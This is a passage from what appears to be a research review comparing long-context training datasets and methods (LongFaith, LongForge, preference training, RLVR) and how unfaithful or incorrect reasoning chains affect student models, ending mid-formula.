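A student that answered every question correctly in this way would score about 4 out of 100. On LongBench's multi-document questions, the Llama students trained on LongFaith and SeaLong each scored 3.3. Those trained on the other older sets scored between 13.5 and 20.

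The results on LongBench's artificial tasks are similar. These tasks require an exact match, and two of the three involve picking which of 30 passages fits a given summary, so random guessing would score about 3% on each. LongFaith's Qwen student averaged 0.4 on the artificial tasks but scored 85.3 on RULER, which mostly tests finding things in long texts. The student could evidently search a document, and it most likely lost marks on the artificial tasks because of how it presented its answers.

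Two of the Llama student's other scores may have the same cause. It got 20.8 on LongBench v2, which is worse than guessing, and 0.00 on MRCR with all three seeds.

### LongCrafter's comparison

Yuan and colleagues' retest of four older training sets avoids the problem with F1 because GPT-5 judged the answers. In a spot check, its verdicts matched human verdicts 99.5% of the time. One of the models they fine-tuned was the same pretrained Llama-3.1-8B.

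LongFaith was the best older set on LongBench in that retest. The Llama model fine-tuned on it scored 56.5% on the MuSiQue questions, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 3.3 for multi-document questions on the same benchmark unless the scoring differs. Yuan and colleagues used LoRA, while Chen and colleagues updated all the weights, which may account for some of the gap. But the difference in scoring is enough to explain LongFaith's drop from the top to near the bottom on LongBench.

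It does not explain all of LongFaith's low average in the LongForge experiment. Without LongBench, LongFaith stays sixth on Llama and moves up only from sixth to fifth on Qwen, where it is then within 0.3 points of third place. LongFaith's Qwen student also had the best HELMET and LongBench v2 scores of any student trained on the older sets, so its results were uneven.

Students trained on LongFaith did poorly on LooGLE in both experiments. In LongForge's experiment, the Llama student trained on LongFaith scored 51.7, while students trained on the other older sets, apart from SeaLong, scored between 60.7 and 63.0.

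Yuan and colleagues also placed the relevant document at different positions among 20 candidates. As the document moved later, accuracy in finding it fell to about 71% for LongFaith's Llama student and about 40% for LongReward-SFT's Qwen student. LongCrafter's students found it almost every time. In one example, the student trained on LongFaith made a different kind of mistake when asked which actress made her last film appearance in a 1964 film by the director of *Vera Cruz*. It identified the film, *Hush... Hush, Sweet Charlotte*, but named its star, Bette Davis, instead of Mary Astor.

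The official instruct models averaged about 42.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 40.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, and none of the students trained on older sets matched them overall. LongForge's main results cannot show whether any of the seven sets made a model worse, because they include scores for these instruct models but not for the starting models.

LongForge's results also contradict the LongFaith experiment, almost completely reversing its ranking of the six older sets that appear in both. The correlation is below −0.95 when the sets are ranked by SubEM on MuSiQue in the LongFaith experiment and by the Llama students' average in LongForge. SeaLong goes from first in the LongFaith experiment to last in LongForge, and LongMIT goes from last to first.

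Differences in faithfulness cannot explain the opposite results, since the training sets are the same. The starting model, the tests and the scoring all changed. SubEM favors long responses and F1 on whole responses penalizes them, so wordy student models should get opposite results under the two metrics.

### Breadth, depth and the value of cleaner reasoning

LongForge-1 has fewer unsupported steps than the older sets, and models trained on it perform better. Chen and colleagues accept an answer into the set only if it covers everything the question asks and all or nearly all its steps hold, which gives the set a mean correctness of 0.928. Models fine-tuned on LongForge-1 beat those fine-tuned on LongMagpie by 3.0 points with Llama and 2.2 with Qwen. But LongForge-1's answers also contain more evidence and more reasoning steps, and a newer model wrote them, so these differences could also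 explain the gains.

To find out how much the extra evidence and steps contribute, the researchers selected another set from the same pool of questions and answers, using examples that had passed the same checks but resembled the older sets in structure. Mean breadth fell from 12.2 to 4.4 and mean depth from 2.9 to 1.95. The Qwen student's average score fell by 1.16 points, from 56.90 to 55.74, and it scored lower on every benchmark. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.1, so the drop is very unlikely to be noise. The experiment does not show how much breadth and depth each matter, because they changed together. The researchers did not repeat it on Llama.

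Comparing this reduced set with LongMagpie also gives a rough estimate of how much cleaner reasoning helps. The reduced set has about the same depth as LongMagpie and somewhat less breadth. All of its examples have a correctness of at least 0.75, whereas 29% of LongMagpie's are below 0.5. Yet the student model trained on the reduced set scored only one point higher than the one trained on LongMagpie, 55.74 to 54.74.

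Even that one-point gain may not come from the reasoning. The questions are also different, the answers are more complete, and LongMagpie's teacher was an older model, from the Qwen2.5 generation. Replacing LongForge's teacher, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Qwen3.8-27B made little difference, but both are recent models, so this doesn't rule out an effect from LongMagpie's older teacher. However, lower breadth may have lowered the reduced set's score, so the benefit of correctness could be larger than one point.

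The improvement over LongMagpie does not come only from using different documents. Training on new questions and answers about documents drawn only from LongMagpie's collection still gave an average of 56.4, 1.6 points above LongMagpie's own average.

Chen and colleagues did not train a student on the same data without the correctness check. Such an experiment would probably show little effect, because 87.5% of their teacher's first answers passed the checks. Removing the checks would change only about one example in eight. By comparison, 55.5% of examples in the seven older sets would pass the checks.

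Covering more of each document also seems to help. LongForge-N groups about five questions on the same document into one conversation, so the answers draw evidence from 52% of the document's sections on average, compared with 10% for LongForge-1. Llama scored 1.8 points higher when trained on LongForge-N than on LongForge-1, and Qwen scored 1.0 higher, even though LongForge-N's mean correctness is slightly lower, at 0.918. The number of questions does not seem to explain the gains, since training Qwen on four times as many LongForge-1 examples raised its average score by only 0.1.

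### Comparing chains for the same questions

Most of these comparisons change the questions and the answers together. *Context-CoT* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building equal-sized training sets, all from one pool of documents, questions and reference answers. The documents contain fictional, altered or obscure information, so a student model cannot rely much on facts from its earlier training.

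They compare the student before fine-tuning with students trained on three kinds of response:

- the reference answer alone
- a reasoning chain from a teacher that saw the reference answer
- a chain from a teacher that did not see it, which a judge then checked against the hidden answer and a list of criteria

The last of these is their own method, and they report that it clearly outperforms the others on CL-Bench, a benchmark of 1,899 tasks that require applying new information from a long text. A response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion for its task.

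The result is relevant to LongFaith, whose teacher also sees the answer before writing. Jin and colleagues argue that such a teacher may justify the answer after the fact instead of deriving it from the text, and that the student then learns to do the same. But their comparison does not isolate this effect. When several chains passed the judge, they kept the one best suited to the student, based partly on whether its steps were similarly difficult for that student. The better results could come from this selection as much as from more faithful reasoning.

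LongMagpie's existing questions and answers would allow a more direct test. Researchers could run the analyzer over more of the set, then train one student on examples with mostly supported steps and another on examples with mostly unsupported steps, matching the two groups for breadth, depth and answer length. If 29% of examples have mostly unsupported steps, researchers would need to check about 7,000 to find 2,048 such examples. LongMagpie's inputs are short, so this should take far fewer than the 2.78 million model calls that Chen and colleagues used on LongForge's own data.

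## Why can wrong reasoning be nearly harmless in mathematics?

In mathematics, student models trained only on reasoning that ends in a wrong answer do almost as well as those trained on correct reasoning. This result probably applies only partly to long documents, because even a wrong calculation shows a model how to calculate, while a response written without the documents is an example of ignoring them. If the result applied fully, unsupported steps would hardly matter.

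### Training only on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had the model Qwen3-4B write 16 chains for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A program compared every final answer with the known one, which gave 22,222 correct chains and 25,778 incorrect ones. The researchers trained separate students on the two groups and tested them on five collections of problems, averaging over 16 attempts per problem. These are the average accuracies with the usual loss:

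| Student | Before training | Trained on correct chains | Trained on incorrect chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, pretrained | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

The researchers also repeated the runs with a different loss function. Across both sets of runs, the students trained on incorrect chains reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones and kept 94.7% of the gain. Results were similar with a teacher from another model family, with much longer chains, and with science questions as training data.

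Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model in the LongFaith experiments, kept 9.2 points of its 11.7-point gain, the smallest share in the table. It kept about 95% with the other loss function, so the low figure may be noise.

The incorrect training set is also 16% larger than the correct one and contains more attempts at hard problems. A problem that the teacher solved 15 times out of 16 contributes 15 chains to the correct set and only one to the incorrect set. Both differences could slightly favor the students trained on incorrect chains.

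The students even improved on the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B solved 13.1% of these problems before training, 36.4% after training on correct chains and 34.6% after training on incorrect ones. Every incorrect chain ended in a wrong answer, so a student that had memorized those chains would have scored close to zero.

One of the incorrect chains suggests why they do so little damage. The problem asks for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4, or 502. The incorrect chain gives the general form of the terms and cancels them, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and arrives at 503/2. A student model trained to imitate this chain is still trained on nearly everything a correct solution requires.

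A rough calculation suggests that most steps in an incorrect chain may be sound. The teacher got 46% of its attempts right. If every chain had ten steps and each step failed independently, a 7.4% failure rate per step would produce that accuracy. Chains with wrong answers would then contain 1.4 failed steps on average, and 86% of their steps would be correct.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that early errors typically propagate to the end of a reasoning chain, but the later steps can still be valid calculations on a wrong number. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect chains were nearly correct, and that their conclusion applies more to local errors than to reasoning that has completely broken down.

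### How much damage can a chain take?

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged chains on purpose. They took 4,618 correct chains from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, altered them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For the version with wrong answers, they used a similar number of chains that had failed on their own. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

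| Training chains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Training on wrong answers reduced the student's gain by 3.2 points, mostly because it solved three fewer problems on a single 30-problem test. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, and deleting them left the student worse than before training. Deletion also made the student's responses much shorter, which may explain part of the loss.

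The last row is the closest mathematical equivalent to an ungrounded response. Each inserted step came from a correct chain but was unrelated to the problem in the prompt. The student scored 12 points below the starting model. When the researchers replaced only a third of the steps, the student scored 63.7, so a moderate amount of irrelevant reasoning did little harm.

Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) found in *Stepwise-Querying* that some wrong chains do lower scores. They trained four student models on correct chains, either alone or mixed with incorrect ones, and tested them on grade-school word problems. Adding incorrect chains with many valid steps raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Adding incorrect chains with few valid steps lowered it for all four students. This fits the other two experiments if accuracy depends on how much of the chain is sound rather than on whether its last line is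 correct.

### Why documents may be different

The chain that ends in 503/2 uses the numbers in the problem, whereas the Loughborough chain uses none of the documents, so a student that learns to make that chain more probable has to rely on something other than them.

A simple derivation shows what this does to a student that fits its training data perfectly. Suppose that for a certain kind of prompt, a share a of the targets gives answer A and the rest give answer B. If the student assigns probability p to A, its average loss is

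loss = −a × log p − (1 − a) × log(1 − p)

The slope of this function is −a/p + (1 − a)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = a. The student therefore does best by reproducing the proportions in its training data, and the same holds for any number of possible responses.

Now let a share e of the targets be ungrounded, meaning that they depend on the question Q but not on the documents D. The remaining targets are grounded. If the prompt gives no clue to which kind of target will follow, the best-fitting student is a mixture:

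p(y | D, Q) = (1 − e) × grounded(y | D, Q) + e × ungrounded(y | Q)

The effect on the student's answers depends on how the errors are distributed. For questions like the one about Alanje, suppose that 60% of the targets are ungrounded and always wrong, while the grounded ones always give the correct year, 1698. If the errors are spread evenly over 20 other years, each wrong year has a probability of 3%, and 1698 has 40%. A student that picks its most probable answer is still right every time. But if 80% of the ungrounded targets give 1903, that year has a probability of 48%, and the student picks it instead.

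In general, if c is the share of the ungrounded targets that make the most common mistake, that mistake wins when e × c is greater than 1 − e, or

e > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If c is 5%, more than 95% of the targets would have to be ungrounded, but if c is 100%, just over half would be enough.

Arithmetic slips tend to differ from one problem to the next, so c is probably small in mathematics. But c is not negligible, since *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* assigns 93.5% of 601 incorrect chains to one or more of six types of error. However, two chains with the same type of error can end in different numbers.

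Ungrounded responses also contain different false claims, but they all come from answering from memory instead of reading the context. If the student learns a general choice between reading and recalling, every ungrounded example pushes it toward recalling, and c is effectively 100%. This is the main reason to doubt that the mathematical result carries over.

Even scattered errors harm a student model that samples its responses instead of always taking the most probable one, because each step adds a chance of failure.

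### Where the derivation holds and where it fails

The random digits provide a good test of the derivation. If Li and colleagues drew the replacements evenly from 0 to 9, then with 70% of the digits replaced, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. With all of them replaced, every digit, including the correct one, appears 10% of the time. The student scored 62.0 with 70% replaced and 2.7 with all replaced, so its score collapsed where the derivation predicts.

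But this argument is idealized, and real students do not fit their training data perfectly. None of the incorrect chains in Yu and colleagues' experiment ended in the correct answer. Applied to whole answers, the derivation implies that a student trained on those chains would never solve the problems, but Qwen3-4B solved a third of them.

Applying it to single steps helps, but not enough. If a student copied the step frequencies from the rough calculation above, each step would be right 86% of the time, and a sampled ten-step chain would be error-free only 23% of the time. The researchers sampled the students' responses without favoring the most probable tokens and still found almost no gap between the two groups, so the students must have kept much of their own ability to calculate.

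The same caution applies to documents. In LongFaith's version written without documents, e is close to 1 for the reasoning steps. The student trained on it should have learned to ignore the documents entirely, but its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose by almost 17 points. The training was short, and the final answers still agreed with the documents, so training still favored using them to some extent.

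### Does training change how much a model reads?

Experiments on memory and context support the central part of the argument, that students learn to rely on documents when the training answers depend on them. In the most direct experiment, *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every question came with eight documents, and the researchers varied only whether none, four or all eight were from the question's field.

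Students trained with relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were none. The questions and answers were the same in each version, so the difference comes from whether the documents were useful during training. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this stronger reliance on documents "context addiction", but it is the desired behavior for a task such as reporting what a contract contains.

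They also looked for the cause inside the models. A transformer's attention layers carry information from one part of the text to another, while researchers associate its feed-forward layers with stored knowledge. Relevant documents shifted the training updates toward the attention layers in 19 of 20 comparisons. Training only the attention layers made the students follow the documents more closely, which had both good and bad effects. Training only the feed-forward layers made them more robust when the documents were missing or misleading.

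The experiment used short answers without reasoning chains, so it did not test unsupported steps directly. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, reports a similar pattern, in which models trained with supplied context paid more attention to it and relied less on memory.

Even entirely faithful examples can weaken a model's reliance on context. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that this reliance rises early in ordinary instruction tuning and then declines. A workshop version of the paper (2025) attributes the decline to examples whose context agrees with what the model already knows, because the model can fit them from memory.

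The share e in the derivation therefore includes every example that the student can fit without the documents, whether or not the example's reasoning is faithful. This share depends on the student. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) makes the same point about which examples depend on their context. Training a second student without documents, as the control does, comes closer to measuring e than checking each step.

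Two comparisons of pretrained and chat-tuned models are mostly consistent with this. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that pretrained models generally follow contradictory context at least as much as their chat-tuned versions, though Qwen3-8B did the opposite. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), chat-tuned models were more likely to reject a false statement in the prompt, but mainly when it was terse and unsupported. Part of the decline in following context may therefore be reasonable skepticism, which would matter less for long documents that explain their claims.

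### Wrong reasoning about a passage

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, came closest to repeating the mathematical experiment with documents. They used rules to create short reasoning chains for three sets of questions about supplied text. Each chain named the type of question and then quoted the fact needed to answer it. For the incorrect version, they substituted the wrong type and an irrelevant fact but kept the correct final answer.

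| Test and student | Answer only | Correct chains | Incorrect chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

The results are mixed. On CoTemp, which asks about events that overlap in time, both small students did better with incorrect chains. On MARCO, which uses real search queries, both did five or six points worse with them. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, one student scored eight points lower with incorrect chains, and the other, the 8B student, scored 2.7 points lower, which could be due to chance.

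One response shows how a student can succeed with a useless chain. The question is where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was employed at Haigazian University. The student quotes an irrelevant line about a job at an air force college in 1959, then correctly answers "History Museum of Armenia". It must have found the answer in the passage without help from its chain.

Skipping the reasoning is easier when one fact is enough to answer the question. A student that does so on multi-hop questions like MuSiQue's is more likely to fail. The texts in this experiment were also short, with at most 1,024 tokens of input and output combined. Even the incorrect CoTemp chains quoted lines from the passage, so unlike the Loughborough chain, they still showed the student to look at it.

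### Facts the student has never seen

Ungrounded chains could also do harm by teaching the student new "facts". Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this using questions without documents. They first asked a pretrained PaLM 2 model each question many times, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

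The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. With longer training they did real harm. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5 on other questions at the best stopping point and 25.8 after 50 epochs. Across all the runs, a simple equation described the results well:

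accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it.

More recent work suggests a reason. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that other researchers had found that after a model learns new facts, it assigns higher probability to the names in them, even in unrelated contexts.

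Supplying the documents should prevent much of this. The founding of a Scottish settlement in Panama may be new to the student, but in a grounded example the student can copy it from the prompt instead of memorizing it. *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) tested a similar idea and found that adding the necessary background to the prompt greatly reduced the harm of training on facts that conflicted with a model's knowledge. An invented bombing in Loughborough isn't in the documents, so the student can only memorize it.

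The standard loss also gives the most weight to improbable tokens. Yu and colleagues show that its gradient is 1/p times that of a loss based on plain probability, where p is the token's probability under the model, so a token with a probability of 1% gets 100 times the weight. An invented name is likely to be improbable, but so is a correct name that the student hasn't yet learned to look up, and the loss weights both in the same way.

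However, new facts probably do not explain the LongFaith result, because its student models trained for only one epoch and had little opportunity to memorize what the teacher had invented. The risk of memorizing invented facts is greater for a developer who trains for many epochs on a small dataset.

### Do students mainly learn the format?

A rival explanation is that student models mostly learn the format, length and style of the chains. Correct and incorrect chains would then work equally well because they look the same, and the student supplies the knowledge itself. Yu and colleagues favor a version of this explanation that emphasizes habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, more than surface style.

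Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.9% of problems on an average attempt, but it solved 50.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct chains raised these figures to 26.5% and 57.5%, and training on incorrect chains raised them to 25.9% and 56.1%. Either way, the model mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

Larger student models also gained about as much from problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight as from randomly selected problems. When only 512 correct reasoning chains were available, adding five incorrect chains for each correct one raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%.

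*Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly found that a student model could learn more from a stronger model's reasoning chains that ended in wrong answers than from human-written solutions. The paper's explanation is that the chains are closer to what the student would write itself, and that this matters more than correctness.

The two explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the training data | If students learn how targets depend on the prompt | If students mainly learn format | Result |
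|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, mostly sound steps | Small loss | No loss | Little or no loss |
| All digits random | Collapse | Little loss | Collapse, from 56.7 to 2.7 |
| Steps from other problems | Large loss | Some loss, because the steps no longer connect | 12 points below the starting model |
| Irrelevant documents, same answers | Less reliance on documents | No change | Less reliance on documents |
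| LongFaith chains written without documents | Large loss | No loss if the chains look alike | MuSiQue score halved |

Format alone cannot explain the random-digit result, because those chains had the same length and layout as the correct ones. Nor can it explain why irrelevant documents made students rely less on documents. But it explains why correct and incorrect chains gave nearly equal results better than the mixture derivation does, so both explanations are probably partly right. Students can get most of their improvement from the format and still learn from the content whether to use the prompt.

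The LongFaith comparison does not settle the matter for long documents, because a teacher without documents may write shorter or vaguer chains. A better experiment would match grounded and ungrounded chains for length and layout, train a student on each set, and test both students on documents that contradict common knowledge. The two should do equally well if only format matters. If ungrounded chains teach a student to ignore documents, the student trained on them should do worse, mostly on documents that contradict common knowledge. MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA could hide this difference, as RAFT's tests could, because their documents come from Wikipedia.

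## Do preference training and reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

Both methods avoid part of the problem. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates every reasoning chain it receives, including the unfaithful ones. Preference training can instead use an unfaithful chain as an example of what not to write, and in reinforcement learning the student writes the chains itself. But faulty questions and wrong reference answers can still mislead the student, and rewarding it only for correct answers does little to teach it to find evidence.

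### Unfaithful chains as rejected examples

Yang and colleagues paired responses from the four versions of their data. In each pair, the chosen response comes from the full version and the rejected one from one of the three faulty versions. For the Alanje question, the student learns to favor the good chain over the 1903 chain, the chain without citation numbers, or the Loughborough chain.

They trained on these pairs with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which adds one term to the usual SFT loss on the chosen chain:

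loss = SFT loss + β × log(1 + odds(rejected) ÷ odds(chosen))

The odds of a response with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and β is 0.1. If the student assigns both chains the same probability, the logarithm is about 0.69 (log 2). If the chosen chain's odds are nine times the other chain's, it falls to about 0.11.

Since the SFT term remains, a student trained this way still imitates the good chains. Comparing it with an SFT student therefore shows what the rejected chains add. These are the exact-match scores with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher:

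| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the good chains | 40.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| Rejecting chains without citations | 43.6 | 53.2 | 56.2 | 51.0 |
| Rejecting chains without ground truth | 44.0 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 51.5 |
| Rejecting chains without documents | 41.4 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 51.3 |
| Rejecting all three kinds | 46.6 | 59.0 | 58.6 | 54.7 |

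Rejecting all three kinds raised the average by 4.9 points, more than sampling error would easily explain. Rejecting one kind at a time raised it by 1.1 to 1.6 points, which could be chance.

On MuSiQue, training the student to imitate chains written without the documents gave by far the worst results, yet using those chains as the rejected examples helped least. One possible reason is that ORPO weights each pair in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 + odds ratio), where the ratio is the chosen chain's odds divided by the rejected chain's. This weight falls from 1/2 when the odds are equal to 1/10 when the chosen chain's odds are nine times higher. The student may learn to tell chains that ignore the documents from the chosen ones so easily that these pairs soon have little effect on training. These chains also lack citations, so the student can make them less likely just by learning to cite.

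Some of the gain has little to do with evidence. On HotpotQA, 14 of the 25 additional correct answers came from comparison questions, which the SFT student had probably learned to answer with a name instead of "yes" or "no".

### The gain depends on the teacher

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other teachers. The table shows how exact match changed from SFT to preference training on all three kinds of rejected chain:

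| Teacher | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +5.8 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +6.0 | +3.6 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | +5.6 | −1.2 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | +6.8 | −4.8 | −5.6 |

Scores on MuSiQue rose by about six points with every teacher, so that gain is probably real. But the training questions also come from MuSiQue, and only the Qwen teacher produced clear gains on both of the other tests. With GPT-4o mini as the teacher, F1 fell from 73.8 to 68.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 70.5 to 65.4 on HotpotQA.

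Those drops may not be stable either. The same preference-trained student had an F1 of 73.7 on LongBench's longer version of 2WikiMultiHopQA, ten points above the SFT student's.

### LongReward's pairs in three experiments

Zhang and colleagues made LongReward's preference pairs by sampling ten responses per prompt from their SFT student, scoring them with GLM-4, and pairing the best with the worst. They then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the SFT student as the reference. The average score on long-document tasks rose from 55.0 to 59.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.6 to 62.1 for GLM-4-9B.

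Pairing a chosen response from GLM-4, a stronger model, with a rejected response from the student gave smaller gains (to 56.2 and 60.5) than ranking the student's own responses.

A third set of pairs came from a reward model that saw the question and response but not the documents, and the averages were 56.2 and 59.9. Yang and colleagues seem to have mistaken this baseline for LongReward itself when they objected that the method scores responses without the long context.

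Preference training had a mixed effect on faithfulness. The share of supported facts in the Llama student's responses rose from 91.9% to 92.9%, but the number of facts per response rose from 22 to 33. By my arithmetic, the number of unsupported facts in a typical response rose from about 1.8 to 2.3. In a blind comparison on 50 requests, two of the researchers still preferred the new responses 54% of the time and the old ones 8% of the time.

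Two other teams tested LongReward's pairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their results conflict. Both used ORPO and measured SubEM on the five English LongBench tasks:

| Experiment | Trained on LongReward-SFT | Trained on LongReward's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 45.0 | 42.2 |
| Li and colleagues (SeaLong) | 47.4 | 50.9 |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the pairs did worse than the SFT data on all eight tests, including the standard version of MuSiQue, where SubEM fell from 48.4 to 46.0. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the pairs did better on four of the five tasks and equally well on MuSiQue, but the average only matched the starting model's 50.8.

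The two teams also got conflicting results with SeaLong's preference pairs. Li and colleagues report an average score of 55.0 with preference training and 52.4 with SFT, and preference training was eight points ahead on MuSiQue. In the LongFaith experiment, the model trained on SeaLong's pairs scored about six points lower on MuSiQue than the model trained on SeaLong's SFT data. Li and colleagues' prompt asked for a plan while Yang and colleagues' asked for citations, and the training settings may also have differed.

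LongReward's preference pairs pose another difficulty because they were sampled from a different student model. For a new starting model, both responses are another model's text, and ORPO's SFT term trains it to imitate the chosen one. More generally, preference training does not protect against unsuitable data. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on UltraFeedback, a collection of mostly short responses rated by GPT-4, its long-context average fell from 50.8 to 35.1.

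### Letting the student write the reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no written chains. The developer supplies documents, a question and a reference answer. The student makes several attempts, and a program checks each final answer. In the common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

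Suppose two of eight attempts at the Alanje question give the correct answer, 1698. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the two correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the incorrect attempts less likely. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the student learns nothing from the question.

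The student therefore never copies the teacher's fabrications. It also isn't given the reference answer, so it cannot work backward from 1698 as the Loughborough chain does. But if the teacher had supplied 1903 as the reference answer, the same procedure would reward attempts that include a made-up British colonization and penalize those that reach the right year.

Wan and Chen (2026), in *LONGZERO*, give a real example of a faulty question, which asks who founded a certain rail freight operator. One document names Demetrios Kostas and another names Anastasia Kostas, but the student earns the reward only if it answers Demetrios.

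This question passed a filter that keeps only questions the student answers inconsistently. The filter is sensible because GRPO learns nothing from the other questions, and it removes some faulty ones. For example, it discarded one whose reference answer was 1897, because all four attempts gave earlier years that also appeared in the documents. But contradictory evidence makes a student answer inconsistently, so questions with this fault can pass. Only 17.7% of the questions passed for one student, so if 3% of all questions were contradictory and every one passed, they would make up 17% of that student's training set. Wan and Chen do not report the actual share.

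### Questions from a teacher or from the student

LongZero has the student write its own training questions. The student first writes a short specification of a fictional world, with the facts, questions and answers, and then expands the facts into eight long documents. The answers therefore exist before the documents, and a program checks that they appear in the text. The training set also includes MRCR-style retrieval tasks.

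Wan and Chen compared this with questions from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a teacher with 397 billion parameters. The teacher wrote questions about real web documents and checked its answers by attempting each question again. In both cases the researchers kept only questions of suitable difficulty for the student and used the same retrieval tasks, prompt and reward. A third training set used HotpotQA questions with human-verified answers and extra distracting documents. These are the averages over five benchmarks:

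| Source of the reasoning questions | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.68 | 44.63 |
| 397B-parameter teacher | 55.99 | 44.83 |
| HotpotQA | 56.57 | 45.03 |
| The student itself | 57.42 | 45.66 |

The student's own questions led to higher scores than the teacher's in nine of ten comparisons, one per benchmark per model, but the average leads are only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Each score is the mean of two evaluation runs of a single trained model. A rough calculation from the benchmark sizes gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for the difference between two averages, if we treat the students as independent. The true figure is lower because the students answered the same benchmark questions, but the leads are still weak evidence.

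With the teacher's questions, Qwen3-8B ended only slightly below its starting score on two of the five benchmarks. On FRAMES, a set of multi-document questions about Wikipedia articles, its score fell from 48.00 to 47.94. On AA-LCR, which uses very long document sets, it fell from 2.5 to 1.0, a difference of three answers out of 200. Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved on all five benchmarks with the teacher's questions.

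The sets also differ in ways unrelated to who wrote them. The median prompt was about 4,700 tokens for the teacher's questions and 14,600 to 19,400 for the students'. The students' documents were fictional, so memorized facts were little help. The program also accepted alternative wordings of the answers to the students' questions but only one wording for the teacher's, so it probably marked more correct attempts at the teacher's questions as wrong.

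Training on HotpotQA's human-verified answers gave only 0.6 and 0.2 points more than training on the teacher's answers. The comparison is loose because the HotpotQA runs used a different prompt and reward, but it gives no sign that wrong reference answers held the students back much. The HotpotQA questions came from *LoongRL*'s data pipeline but left out its main addition, which hides the real question behind chains of random identifiers. With that addition, *LoongRL* reports much larger gains of 23.5 and 21.1 points on multi-hop questions for two Qwen2.5 models, so task design may matter more than who wrote the question.

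### Why a correct answer does not reward grounding

A student can sometimes reach the reference answer from memory or by guessing, and the reward is then the same as for careful reading. Even when it needs the documents, an answer-only reward gives it little help in finding them. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, derived a limit on how strongly such a reward encourages a student to select a needed passage:

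signal ≤ p × (1 − p) × δ × Pr(the other passages that make it useful are already selected)

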